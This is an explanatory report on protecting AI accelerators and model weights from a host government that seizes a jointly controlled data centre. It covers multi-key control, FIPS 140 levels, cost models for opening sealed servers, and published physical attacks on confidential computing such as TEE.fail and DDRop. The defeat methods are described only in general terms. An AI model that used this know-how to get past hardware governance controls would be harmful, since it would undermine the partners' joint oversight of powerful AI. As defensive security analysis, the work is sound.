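# Tamper evidence, tamper resistance and tamper response for seized AI hardware

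## What a holder gains by seizing AI hardware

Tamper protection defends a device against someone who has physical possession of it and wants to open it, alter it or read its secrets. Tamper resistance makes interference slow or expensive. Tamper evidence shows a later inspector that interference took place. Tamper response makes the device erase its secrets or disable itself when its sensors detect an intrusion. Engineers have used these protections on cryptographic equipment for decades. They matter to artificial intelligence because several researchers have proposed that groups of governments use cryptographic keys to jointly control powerful AI systems whose machines are all in one country. The *holder* is the party that physically possesses the machines, whether or not it has any right to use them. Its *partners* have keys but no machines.

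### Accelerators, weights and keys

AI developers train and run their models on accelerators, specialised chips that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs are the most common kind. Training produces the weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that make up the finished model. The weights are stored as files, and anyone with a readable copy can run the model. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts the investment behind one set of leading weights at hundreds of millions of dollars and warns that a thief could easily use them.

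Encryption at rest makes the file on a disk useless to anyone without the key, but it does not protect a running model, because the chip needs the unencrypted numbers to calculate with. Confidential computing narrows this gap. The processor encrypts whatever it sends out to memory, using a key that the operator's software cannot reach. It also signs a report of the software it has loaded, which a distant party can check before releasing any secrets. Nvidia has extended the scheme to accelerators and the links between them. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found that it reduced throughput by about 1 to 3% for a well-configured model answering queries and by 10 to 13% for training on eight accelerators. They measured only performance and assumed that the security holds.

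That security has an exception central to the problem of seizure. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) write in *AMD SEV-SNP*, a primer on AMD's version for server processors, that the design does not defend against physical attacks on a running machine. A cloud company usually owns the machine and also runs the software that manages it. AMD's design protects against that software but assumes the company will not tamper with the hardware. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), designers deliberately gave up resistance to physical attack to keep overhead very low. The signed report does not help, because it contains no evidence about the room in which the machine stands, as *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out. These products assume that whoever controls the building is honest, so they do not protect against physical attacks by a government that has taken it over.

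Multi-key control requires a set number of parties to each supply a key or signature before a system will act. Designers can build it by splitting a decryption key *s* among, for example, five parties. They choose a random curve, f(x) = s + ax + bx², with arithmetic modulo a large prime, and give each party one point on it. Any three parties can combine their points to recover *s*, while two learn nothing about it because their points fit every possible value. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) outlines a use of multi-key control in which chips would encrypt the weights during training and several parties would have to authorise decryption together.

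Alternatively, each party signs a request with its own private key, and a component inside the machine unlocks the chip once it has counted enough valid signatures. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a 2024 proposal of this type, whose proposers compared it to permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons that need several authorised people to agree. The most concrete political plan is *An international project to develop AGI*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The United States would have 52% of the votes and half the data centres. Each founding state would receive part of the encrypted weights, and the leaders of all the founding states would have access to switches that shut the data centres down. One aim, according to a companion essay, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, is to prevent any single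 country from controlling the resulting system.

The mathematics of these schemes is very strong against a holder that stays outside the machine. One party with one point cannot recover a key that takes three, however much computing power it has. But to run the model, the parties must combine their points inside a machine, which from then on contains both the key and the readable weights. Signature counting is weak in a different way, because the accelerator can calculate for anyone who can feed it instructions and the counter is only a component that blocks them. A holder that removes or bypasses the counter has a working accelerator. A key rule therefore binds the holder only while the machine that enforces it is intact.

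### An example site

In a hypothetical example, five governments share control of an AI system, which needs signatures from any three of them to run. One of the five hosts the site, which has 10,000 accelerators in 1,250 sealed servers of eight. The host has one signature and needs two more from its four partners, so any three partners can stop the system from running by refusing to sign.

The model's weights take up 1 terabyte (TB), the size of a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per number. Each accelerator has 192 gigabytes (GB) of memory, so a server with eight of them has 1,536 GB, enough to hold the whole model and about 500 GB of working data. The server that Asad and Grunseid tested was similar, with eight Nvidia B200 accelerators that each had 183 GB of usable memory, or 1,464 GB in all. The example assumes that every server answers queries independently and therefore holds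 a complete copy of the model. A larger model, or one still in training, could be spread over several servers, and a holder would then have to get into all of them.

### Theft, secret tampering and open seizure

Someone might steal a few devices. Nvidia's H100 and H200 are portable enough to smuggle, but the much larger Cerebras WSE-3 is not, according to a footnote in Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges chip theft probably much easier to prevent than theft of weights, and suggests that ordinary fences and cameras would be enough if the parties monitored them jointly. A thief also has to unplug the machine, which is a handicap because memory encryption defends against offline analysis of memory modules, as *Proof of Cloud* explains.

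*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes a small rule-checking processor inside a sealed casing for each accelerator, and sorts likely attackers by whether they mind being caught. A *covert holder* still claims to comply, and tampers only if it expects not to be found out. For a company, this means using a handful of trusted employees and a few devices that it could plausibly report as lost. Petrie and Aarne cite Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, which involved dozens of staff, as a precedent. They suggest that a state could assign hundreds of specialists, and might even have helped to design the hardware, which would have let it plant a weakness in advance. A covert holder could also gain from stealing a device's signing key, which would let it forge reports of good behaviour. Researchers have already extracted the secret behind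 such reports from an early generation of AMD processors, as Asad and colleagues recount.

In an open seizure, a host government or operator takes the site and does not care who knows. Petrie and Aarne call this attacker overt; this report will use *open holder*. They imagine thousands of experts working on the hardware, though their staffing figures are guesses. An open holder can ignore the inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence services that constrain a covert holder. The same government can also be covert first and open later, studying the machines quietly for a year and seizing them once it has a method.

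Either sort of holder has advantages that a burglar lacks. It controls the building, so it can work on the hardware for months. It can also move servers to a laboratory with equipment too heavy or delicate for a break-in, and it has 1,250 specimens, so it can risk ruining some. The period that matters is the *time to use*, which is how long the holder needs after taking the hardware to be able to use it against its partners' wishes.

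The holder also gains the staff, who know the cooling, the wiring and the repair routine. These machines need frequent maintenance. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training run for Llama 3, which used 16,000 accelerators and was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Meta traced 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware faults. A covert holder could hide tampering among such repairs, so Petrie and Aarne want maintenance to follow a controlled procedure. Finally, a holder that can buy the same accelerators or sealed servers can practise on them before it touches the shared site. Partners could refuse to sell the sealed version to anyone, but that does not help with the servers already in the host's halls.

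### One copy of the weights, thousands of machines

A holder may want the model weights or the computing power. Petrie and Aarne note that taking sensitive data might require compromising only one device, while escaping a limit on use might require modifying thousands or millions.

Suppose the holder tries to open all 1,250 servers, and each attempt independently has the same chance *p* of yielding a readable copy and a usable machine. The chance of getting at least one copy is 1 − (1 − *p*)^1250, and the average number of servers unlocked is 1,250 × *p*.

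| Chance of success per server | Chance of at least one copy of the weights | Servers unlocked, on average | Accelerators unlocked, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | over 99.99% | 12.5 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 71% | 1.25 | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 12% | 0.125 | 1 |

A seal that fails one time in a hundred would protect 99% of the site's computing power but almost certainly not the weights. This estimate assumes that attempts are independent and that each server still contains the weights when the holder gets to it. Attempts are not fully independent, because a holder learns from its failures and becomes more likely to succeed, while a design with no flaw the holder can exploit would defeat all 1,250 attempts. Whether the weights are still in the servers depends on tamper response.

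Once the holder has one readable copy, the other 1,249 seals no longer protect the secrecy of the weights. It can run the model on any server with enough memory, including one it bought legally, and its partners cannot recall the copy. The file's size is no longer much of a defence either, because a holder that owns the building does not need to smuggle the file out. The IAPS report's reasonable point that a terabyte is hard to smuggle out applies to a network that defenders are watching. A terabyte takes about 100 seconds to move at the roughly 10 GB per second that Asad and Grunseid measured between a host and one accelerator in confidential mode.

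Each seized machine adds computing power, but a few are of little use to someone who wants to train a leading model. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s over 56 days, according to Petrie and Aarne. That many accelerators would fill 256 of the example site's servers, about a fifth of the total. The comparison is rough, since the H800 is an older chip and newer models may need far more computing. Petrie and Aarne also cite an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that an accelerator generation stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears. Time spent unlocking servers therefore shortens the period in which a holder can use them for that purpose.

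This holds only for physical attacks. If the holder finds a flaw in the software or logic that enforces the rule, it may be able to exploit it on every server, and Petrie and Aarne expect an open holder to look for such a flaw. The partners then can't use the cost of opening one casing to estimate the cost of unlocking the site.

### Data centres on foreign soil

The published plans for data centres abroad include no multi-key site like the example, but host governments are already acquiring the physical position that such a site would give them. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) counts 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and finds that American companies operate 48% of them, weighted by investment. The US government can give orders to those companies, but the host state has the land, the police and its own courts. Brookings warns that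 the host state may also have legal powers to make an operator disclose data or change how it runs a site. Seizure would be the most extreme use of that position. Brookings has not yet estimated how likely any of this is, but its paper opens a nine-month project meant to do so.

The Gulf is the obvious case. The United Arab Emirates plans a five-gigawatt campus that will house Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster involving OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia, according to The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026). The example site's accelerators, at 1,200 watts each, would draw only 12 megawatts. American leverage rests largely on permission to buy. A July 2026 rule lets two Emirati companies, G42 and Core42, import advanced chips without a licence until 6 April 2027, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026). Withdrawing that permission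 would stop further shipments but would not remove the chips already installed. The region is also at risk of war. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres there on 1 March 2026, and the Emirates have since been revising the design of the campus, as sources told Reuters in The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). A government that took over a data centre intact could gain both model weights and computing power, which it could not get by bombing one.

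## Tamper resistance, tamper evidence and tamper response defined

Tamper resistance, tamper evidence and tamper response are separate protections, and a server at the example site could have one without the others. Tamper response also depends on tamper detection, which is defined separately.

### The four terms

A *cryptographic module*, such as the device in which a bank stores its keys, is a set of hardware and software that performs cryptographic functions inside a defined boundary. ISO/IEC's *Physical Security Attacks, Mitigation Techniques and Security Requirements* (2015), a specification from two international standards bodies, defines tamper evidence as an observable sign that someone has tried to compromise a module's security. Tamper detection means that the module automatically determines this has happened, and tamper response is the automatic action it then takes. The usual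 response is zeroization, which destroys stored data so that nobody can retrieve it.

The specification has no entry for tamper resistance, perhaps because resistance is a matter of degree. A cardboard box resists tampering for seconds and a steel safe for hours. The term is useful only as a measure of the time and money that a particular attacker needs to reach a particular goal.

On this definition, tamper evidence shows an attempt, whether or not it succeeded. A torn seal does not reveal whether the holder copied the weights or gave up halfway. Tamper response includes only what the device does by itself, so it does not cover partners cutting off the host's chip supply after finding a torn seal. Detection can also be wrong. Ross Anderson's *Security Engineering* (third edition) mentions security modules that he and his colleagues bought on eBay and found dead on arrival. He points out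 that aircraft holds can get as cold as −40°C, which is enough to trigger a device that destroys its secrets when frozen.

Tamper resistance delays an attacker, which is useful only if someone responds during the delay. In *Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems* (2000), a survey written at IBM, Weingart compares resistance to a bank vault and warns that the owner may never learn of a neat break-in. Tamper evidence is useful only if an inspector can reach the device and detection would lead to a consequence the holder wants to avoid. Weingart insists on a regular audit policy, because tampering goes unnoticed if nobody checks for evidence of it.

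Weingart compares tamper response to a burglar alarm. It can work with nobody watching, but only if it senses the intrusion and erases the secret before the attacker can reach the erasing circuit and disable it. He warns that the fastest methods of penetration can disable the circuit first.

| Protection | What happens when someone interferes | What it needs in order to matter | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
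| Tamper resistance | The holder has to spend time and money | Someone who learns of the attempt and can act before the holder finishes | Nobody acts in time |
| Tamper evidence | A trace remains for an inspector | An inspector with access, and a consequence for the holder | Nobody inspects, the holder forges or repairs the seal, or the holder does not care |
| Tamper detection | A sensor in the device registers the intrusion | A sensor that covers the holder's way in, power to run it, and an alarm or response connected to it | The sensor misses the intrusion, or reacts to something harmless |
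| Tamper response | The device erases its secrets or disables itself | A working sensor, stored energy to carry out the action, and something inside worth destroying | The holder disables the mechanism first, or has another copy of the secret |

Tamper response is useful only if the device holds something worth destroying. If the host has an unencrypted copy of the weights on a disk in the next room, erasing the server's copy does not protect them. Erasing a key may also leave the accelerators usable by whoever seized them.

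Weingart suggests combining the protections by putting a tamper-evident layer over a tamper-resistant one, so that a routine audit finds the damage before the attacker gets through. If a casing takes ten days to open and inspectors come every seven, at least one visit falls during the attack, and the partners have three days or more to act. This works against a holder who wants to keep the attack secret, but a holder who acts openly can lock the inspectors out.

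### Where the words come from

People were destroying cipher keys to prevent their capture decades before standards defined tamper response. Navies weighted their codebooks so that they would sink when thrown overboard, and Russian agencies printed cipher keys on cellulose nitrate, which burns furiously, as Anderson recounts. These methods relied on a person having time to act, and surprise attacks often captured the keys anyway. Engineers therefore automated the job. Some mechanical cipher machines had an early form of tamper response, losing their key settings when anyone opened the case.

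Concern about keys in transit grew after the Walker family sold US Navy key material to the Russians for over 20 years. According to Anderson, engineers wanted to make stolen keys worthless, either by making extraction very difficult or by making it obvious. Making extraction obvious is good enough for a key because its owner can stop using it. Tamper evidence would protect model weights much less than it protected naval keys, because the partners cannot change the weights in a stolen copy.

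A public literature developed in the 1980s, largely around banking and IBM's secure processors. Weingart's bibliography includes David Chaum's 1983 conference paper on "tamper responding systems" and Weingart's own 1987 paper on an IBM prototype. By 2000, Weingart had sorted devices into tamper resistant, tamper responding and tamper evident. He also noted that the US government had worked on the problem for more than 25 years and kept its results classified.

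These terms are still not used consistently. Anderson's chapter is titled "Tamper Resistance", but much of it is about devices that sense an intruder and erase their keys. The ISO/IEC specification repeats Weingart's comparison with an alarm system almost word for word, but replaces his term "tamper responding" with "tamper detection". A vendor that advertises tamper resistance could mean any of the four protections, so a buyer has to ask which one.

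### The four certification levels

Most buyers rely on certificates. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes FIPS 140, a standard for cryptographic modules that US and Canadian agencies use when they buy equipment to protect sensitive but unclassified information. The first version appeared in 1994, and the current one, FIPS 140-3, is NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019). It takes its requirements from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790:2012, and allows national changes to the annexes. Both standards therefore use the same four security levels across eleven areas, such as software, authentication and physical security. Accredited laboratories test modules against the requirements.

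The table follows NIST's *Revised Draft Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2009), a since-retired draft that describes the levels in plain language. For level 4, it also uses FIPS 140-2, the 2001 version of the standard. Details may differ in the current standard, FIPS 140-3, but NIST says the major changes are limited to new requirements on non-invasive attacks, which extract secrets without opening the device.

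| Level | Main physical requirement | Protection this provides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components and nothing more specific | None against a holder |
| 2 | Coatings or seals that an intruder must break to reach the secrets, or pick-resistant locks on covers and doors | Evidence, and a little resistance from the locks |
| 3 | Level 2, plus a high probability of detecting and responding to direct physical access or probing through ventilation holes. This may include a strong enclosure and circuitry that erases unencrypted keys when someone opens a cover or door | Evidence, some resistance, and response at the expected openings |
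| 4 | A complete protective envelope with a very high probability of detecting penetration from any direction, followed by immediate erasure of unencrypted keys. The device must also detect abnormal voltage and temperature and erase its keys, or pass tests under those conditions | Detection and response on every side |

The important step is from level 3 to level 4. A level 3 device can meet the requirement with switches on its doors, which don't detect an intruder who comes through the wall. Anderson calls the gap between the two levels huge and writes that experts often found level 3 devices easy to attack. He says the gap arose because IBM engineers had proposed six levels, and the US government adopted the first three and made the sixth its level 4. Many of the better commercial products were designed to fall between levels 3 and 4, at what the industry calls level 3.5 or 3+.

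A buyer also has to check a module's physical security level separately from its overall level. Under FIPS 140-2, the overall level was the lowest the module earned in any graded area, so a module rated 3 overall could have level 4 physical protection. The edition of the standard also matters, because ISO/IEC's *Security requirements for cryptographic modules* (2025) cancelled and replaced the 2012 edition that FIPS 140-3 cites.

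### What a certificate leaves open

NIST calls the levels "qualitative", and none corresponds to a number of days or dollars needed for an attack. NIST's stated aim is to make any attack cost more than the attacker could gain. Its examples of attackers are hackers, political activists and economic competitors, and a host government is a much stronger opponent than these. Both NIST and ISO/IEC warn that conformity alone does not ensure that a module is secure.

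Laboratories can only check requirements that someone has written a test for. In its summary of the new standard, the testing company atsec (2019) lists a category of "other attacks" for which no testable requirements are available. For these, the vendor specifies its own countermeasures. Anderson adds that the successful attacks he has seen on high-end modules exploited flaws in their logic, not their physical protection. A module with a certified casing can still be insecure if an attacker can get the key from its software by sending the right series of commands.

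For an AI site, the boundary of the certified module may be the biggest gap. The level 3 and level 4 erasure rules apply only to the module's unencrypted secrets, such as keys and passwords. A manufacturer could certify a small key-storage module inside each of the example site's servers and leave the eight accelerators and their memory outside the boundary. The certificate would be accurate, but it would not show that the server erases its readable weights when someone cuts into it. Certifying the whole server would require a boundary around everything in it, including the cooling and the network connections.

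### Cases that strain the definitions

Suppose a camera in the server hall sends live video to the partners, and the holder cuts the feed. Weingart classes cameras, along with guards and badge readers, as *environmental security*, the protection a device gets from its location, rather than as part of the device's physical security. The blank screen is still a kind of tamper evidence because the partners can see it, but it is weak evidence, since a faulty cable would produce the same blank screen and the partners learn nothing about what happens in the hall afterwards. If their software automatically stops sending signatures when the picture drops, this works much like tamper response, but it falls outside the ISO/IEC definition because the server itself takes no action.

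If the host never returns a sealed server for inspection, the server's tamper evidence is useless because the partners can't see whether the seal is broken. The host's refusal shows that it broke the agreement, but not that it tampered with the hardware, since it might refuse out of pride or to hide something unrelated. The partners can avoid this ambiguity by agreeing in advance to treat any server not returned by a certain date as opened. Missing the date then triggers the penalty, and the seal matters only if the server is returned.

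When a device stops sending its "all is well" signal, both tamper evidence and tamper response can be involved. Suppose each server signs a short message every hour with a secret key. If a sensor detects an intrusion and the server erases that key, the erasure is tamper response. The silence that follows is tamper evidence, which the partners can notice remotely. But the signal also stops if the power fails or the holder unplugs the network, without any detection or response, and the partners cannot distinguish these cases from outside. The signal is therefore more informative while it continues than when it stops, provided that the holder cannot extract the key and forge the messages. Confidential computing allows a related process, checking a signed report from a distance, which the 2025 edition of the ISO/IEC standard calls *attestation*.

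A device can also calculate its key from measurements of small physical irregularities in its casing. Drilling a hole changes the measurements, so the device can no longer calculate the right key. The category this protection belongs to depends on whether the device is on. While the device is off, there is no stored key to erase and no sensor or response is active, so the protection is closest to resistance. Weingart classified a similar idea that way: a chip bonded to its barrier so firmly that separating them destroys the chip. While the device is running, the key is in its memory, so the device has to keep measuring the casing and clear the memory when the values change, which is detection and response.

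A licence that lapses belongs to none of the four. Suppose servers need a fresh authorisation from three partners every 30 days, and the partners decline to sign. The servers shut down even though nobody has tampered with them and no sensor has registered an intrusion. A server may erase its keys when the licence runs out, which is zeroization without tamper response. A lapsing licence still depends on the other protections, because a holder that can open the server may be able to alter the clock or bypass the check. The partners can also refuse to renew the licence if a seal is broken or a signal stops.

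### Why "tamper-proof" needs an attacker and a budget

A device that resists one attacker may be easy for another to defeat. *Tamper Resistance* (Anderson and Kuhn, 1996) discusses a Visa security module whose protection a service engineer could disable on one visit, then extract the keys on the next. Banks did not consider this a problem, because they kept the modules under observation in computer rooms and closely controlled service visits. The same module would be weak in a room that the attacker controls. The paper is most concerned with attackers who have unsupervised access to many copies of a device, and a host government that seized the example site would have that access.

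In 1991, IBM tried to specify the attacker by sorting attackers into clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders and funded organisations. Anderson now finds the scheme a bit dated because outsiders can rent equipment that only large laboratories used to have. The host of the example site would count as a funded organisation with its own insiders.

The attacker's goal matters as much as its skill. Suppose opening one sealed server costs $2 million, the weights are worth $500 million to the holder, and accelerators sell for $40,000 each. Opening one server to get the weights repays the cost 250 times over. Opening one for its eight accelerators yields $320,000 of hardware, and opening all 1,250 servers would cost $2.5 billion for $400 million of hardware. By NIST's test of cost against payoff, the casing protects the computing power but not the weights.

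Even that result could easily change. A government that cannot buy accelerators at any price may value them far above $40,000. Much of the $2 million may also go on working out a method, in which case later servers would be much cheaper to open. A useful claim about a casing would therefore be more specific than "tamper-proof". It would name the secret or function the casing protects, the attacker's access, equipment and number of specimens, and the time and money the attacker would need.

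## Tamper resistance: the time and money that physical barriers cost a holder

The time and money a holder needs depend on how many barriers it must cross and what equipment each requires. At the example site, a holder working inwards would meet the perimeter, the rack, the server's casing, any covers and resin inside the casing, the package around each chip, and the chip itself. The table assumes five servers to a rack.

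| Barrier | Class of equipment needed | Breaches needed for all the computing power | Breaches needed for one copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site: fences, guards, locked halls | None, if the holder runs the site | 0 | 0 |
| Rack: a locked cage or cabinet | Hand tools | 250 | 1 |
| Server casing: a sealed metal box | Workshop tools | 1,250 | 1 |
| Covers and potting: inner lids, and hard resin over sensitive circuits | Precision workshop and an electronics bench | 1,250 | 1 |
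| Chip package: the housing around a processor and its memory | A laboratory that opens and examines chips | 10,000 | 8 |
| The chip itself | Semiconductor tools such as a focused ion beam | 10,000 | 8 |

The outermost barriers are worth little against a host government, which takes over the guards along with the site.

Potting, which means filling a casing with hard resin, works well for a small component such as a key-storage module but poorly for an accelerator, because resin traps heat and the chip gives off up to 1,200 watts. Petrie and Aarne describe two other ways to seal an accelerator. One is to put a thin protective layer between the chip and its cooling plate, but that layer would have to conduct heat extremely well. The other is to enclose the cooling plate too, but then the wall needs openings for air or liquid to pass through. For liquid cooling, they suggest a closed loop inside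 the casing that passes its heat to a second loop at the wall.

Petrie and Aarne expect that altering circuits on the chip would require advanced equipment such as a focused ion beam machine, which cuts and deposits material at the scale of a chip's wiring. A government could probably find a few of these machines but might struggle to find dozens. Petrie and Aarne also favour putting a larger enclosure around a protected chip to make such tools harder to position.

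### Small and large boundaries

Designers can draw the protected boundary around one chip, one server, one rack or even a whole data centre. A boundary around one chip has less surface where a flaw could be, and a holder that breaks it gets one accelerator instead of eight or 72.

A small boundary must be integrated more closely with the chip, which usually requires the manufacturer's help. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding protective hardware to all the leading accelerator designs would take one to four years. Older chips would then take another few years to drop out of frontier use, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. A casing built to standard server tray or rack dimensions does not have to fit a particular chip, so engineers could deploy it sooner and add it to existing machines.

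More data also crosses a smaller boundary, and the chip ideally encrypts whatever leaves. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that on an Nvidia H100, encrypting all traffic between the processor and its own memory would take the equivalent of about 11% of the chip's computing power, encrypting its links to other accelerators about 3%, and encrypting its connection to the host computer about 0.5%. A boundary around the whole package avoids the need to encrypt memory traffic because the memory is inside it. A boundary around a server of eight accelerators also avoids most of the encryption between accelerators, if they mainly exchange data with each other.

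The more accelerators a sealed boundary contains, the more often it is likely to need opening for repairs, and each repair gives the holder an opportunity to tamper. If 5% of accelerators fail each year, about a third of servers with eight accelerators and 98% of racks with 72 would have at least one failure within a year. Designers could seal in spare accelerators and let the system run without the failed ones. Petrie and Aarne think this would be easier in Nvidia's 72-accelerator rack, where the chips connect through central switches, than in Google's grid layout, where a failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

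Designers face a similar choice with the component that enforces a usage rule. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares two proposals. One spreads up to 10,000 small licence-checking blocks across the chip, each controlling some essential logic, and uses less than 1% of an H100's transistors. The other puts a single rule-checking processor inside an enclosure. Ansari considers the enclosed processor easier to harden but a single point of failure, while the scattered blocks provide redundancy but are exposed across the chip's surface with no common barrier. A holder would have to defeat many blocks, though one flaw in their shared design could be enough to defeat them all.

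### Fixed cost and cost per server

A holder pays once to develop a method and then pays again for every server it opens:

total cost = fixed cost + cost per server × number of servers

Suppose developing the method costs $10 million and opening each server costs $20,000. The total for all 1,250 servers would then be $10 million + $25 million = $35 million. If the holder has twenty benches that each open two servers a day, they would open 40 a day and finish the whole site in about 31 days, but the first server would be open after half a day.

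The table compares these figures with the price of the accelerators, again assuming $40,000 each. The middle row is for a cluster of 2,048 accelerators, the number DeepSeek used to train V3.

| Servers opened | Total cost | Average cost per server | Time | Price of the same accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.02 million | $10.02 million | half a day | $320,000 |
| 256 | $15.1 million | $59,000 | 6.4 days | $82 million |
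| 1,250 | $35 million | $28,000 | 31 days | $400 million |

At these prices, a holder that only wants hardware would lose money by opening one server but save a great deal by opening all of them, because unlocking the site costs less than a tenth of what its accelerators would cost to buy. The earlier assumption of $2 million per server gave the opposite result, so the outcome depends heavily on the per-server cost, which nobody outside a few laboratories could estimate well.

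A holder who wants the weights needs to open only one server, so almost all of the cost is the fixed cost of developing the method. If the weights are worth $500 million to the holder, that is about 50 times the $10.02 million cost of opening the first server. Making each server ten times as expensive to open, at $200,000, would add only $180,000 to the cost of the first copy but $225 million to the cost of opening the whole site. To protect the weights by resistance alone, the partners would have to make the method extremely expensive or slow to develop. They could protect the computing power by raising the cost of opening each server, but that cost would have to reach about $312,000 before opening the site cost as much as buying its accelerators.

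The partners could also make the holder pay the fixed cost more than once by using several casing designs. If the site used five designs that each needed a separate $10 million method, opening every server would cost $75 million instead of $35 million. But the first copy of the weights would cost no more than before, and possibly less, because the holder could start with the weakest design.

A holder may have paid the fixed cost and spent the preparation time before the seizure, by practising on its own servers or obtaining the method from someone else. The 31 days begin only when the holder has a working method, trained staff and equipped benches, and developing the method could take much longer than using it. A holder that prepared in secret could start on the day of the seizure and lose only 2 to 3% of the 2.7 to 3.9 years for which Epoch AI expects an accelerator to remain useful for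 frontier work. Whether 31 days is long enough depends on what the partners can do in that time.

Petrie and Aarne write that scaling up a hardware attack depends on its success rate and the supply of equipment, as well as the time and cost of each modification. If one attempt in five ruins the server, the same $35 million yields 1,000 working servers but destroys accelerators that would cost $80 million to replace. Equipment may be the tighter limit, since a government can easily find more money but may have to wait months for another specialised machine.

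If each accelerator instead had its own enclosure that took half a day to open, the same twenty benches would need 250 days to open all 10,000, or 18 to 25% of the accelerators' useful life. If every attempt succeeded, the holder would reach the weights just as quickly, because it could work on a server's eight accelerators at once. If most attempts failed, the weights could be much better protected. Each accelerator holds about an eighth of the model, so the holder must succeed at each of the eight positions, though it can combine pieces from different servers if they all divide the model in the same way. With a one-in-1,000 chance of success per enclosure, the chance of obtaining a complete copy falls from 71% to about 7%. With a one-in-100 chance, it stays above 99.99%.

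### The record of certified modules

The best evidence about strong enclosures comes from cryptographic modules. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with the top FIPS 140 rating, level 4, sold by IBM and a smaller company, Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them. The two companies have published little about how the protections work, probably because hardware designers commonly rely on keeping them secret. Petrie and Aarne attribute this reliance on secrecy to attackers having more of an advantage in hardware security than in cryptography.

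This record suggests that ordinary thieves and most academic laboratories cannot defeat the modules. It is much weaker evidence about governments, which would usually keep a successful method secret to keep using it. It also does not apply directly to AI hardware, because engineers would have to adapt the enclosures to the shape and heat of accelerators.

In 2001, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge extracted a key from an older IBM device, the 4758 coprocessor. They exploited a flaw in the software that handled its commands, so they did not have to get through the casing. In the cost model, a flaw like this brings the cost per server close to zero.

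### Physical attacks on confidential computing

There is far more public evidence about the weaker protection in ordinary servers. Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly defeated confidential computing by attacking the connection between a server's processor and its main memory. They worked on unsealed machines, so their results show what a holder could do after opening the casing.

Researchers disclosed two of these attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, in autumn 2025. Both extracted protected data from servers but worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory. According to SecurityWeek, Intel and AMD replied that attacks requiring physical access are outside their products' threat model, meaning the attackers and methods a product is meant to withstand.

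A third attack, TEE.fail, followed within weeks and worked on servers with the newer DDR5 memory. The equipment cost less than $1,000, and the researchers extracted secret keys from fully updated Intel and AMD machines, as The Hacker News (2025) reported. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) puts the time needed at three minutes and adds that the attacker must also control the server's operating system. The holder of a data centre usually has that control. Intel and AMD repeated that physical attacks were out of scope, and SC Media reported that neither company intended to issue a fix.

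TEE.fail also affected accelerators, although the researchers did not have to break into one. Nvidia's scheme relies on the server processor to attest to the system, so an attacker with keys stolen from the processor can run AI workloads without the claimed protections. This seriously weakens multi-key control if partners rely on a server's signed report before they send their shares of a decryption key. A covert holder that forged the report would receive the shares on a machine it fully controls. An open holder would gain less because its partners would already have stopped sending shares.

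The most recent attack, described in *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026), used a low-cost device to interfere with protected virtual machines on Intel and AMD servers. On Intel servers, the researchers also forged the evidence that a virtual machine is trustworthy. Earlier DDR5 equipment was bulky and slowed the memory down, which made it easier to notice. The new device fits on a compact board, runs at the memory's full speed and takes minutes to install.

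These attacks are cheap enough that confidential computing adds very little to the holder's cost. Even buying a separate $1,000 device for each of the example site's servers would cost $1.25 million. At three minutes a server, one person could finish in about 63 hours. Almost all the resistance would therefore have to come from the sealed casing.

A software update is unlikely to solve the problem. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper on defending against such attacks, fixing TEE.fail and Battering RAM would require changes to the encryption hardware inside the processor. An earlier Intel design resisted this class of attack, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. *TEE Anchor* therefore concludes that waiting for robust hardware fixes is unrealistic for now. It also notes that tightly guarded data centres are harder to attack in this way, which helps a cloud customer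 but not the partners.

Voltage glitching, a different class of attack, has worked on an accelerator chip itself. A researcher called Kate disturbed the power supply of an Nvidia mining card and re-enabled memory and computing units that Nvidia had disabled at the factory, according to TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX*. The card contains the same chip as the A100, a data-centre accelerator from 2020. TechRadar cautions that only one benchmark supports the claim that the unlocked card is faster than an A100. Kate said she had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra design the circuit board for the attack. If AI systems can do more of this work, they will lower the fixed cost of developing a method, which is the cost that matters most for protecting weights.

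### What the chipmakers do not claim to protect

Nvidia's position is similar to Intel's and AMD's. Petrie and Aarne wrote in 2025 that Nvidia did not claim its confidential computing was secure against sophisticated physical tampering. Independent researchers often exclude similar attacks from their analyses. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis, assumes an attacker who can remove Nvidia accelerators from a server and alter their firmware, but it leaves out attacks that open the chip package to read the memory inside. A lack of reported flaws inside the package may therefore only mean that few people have looked for them.

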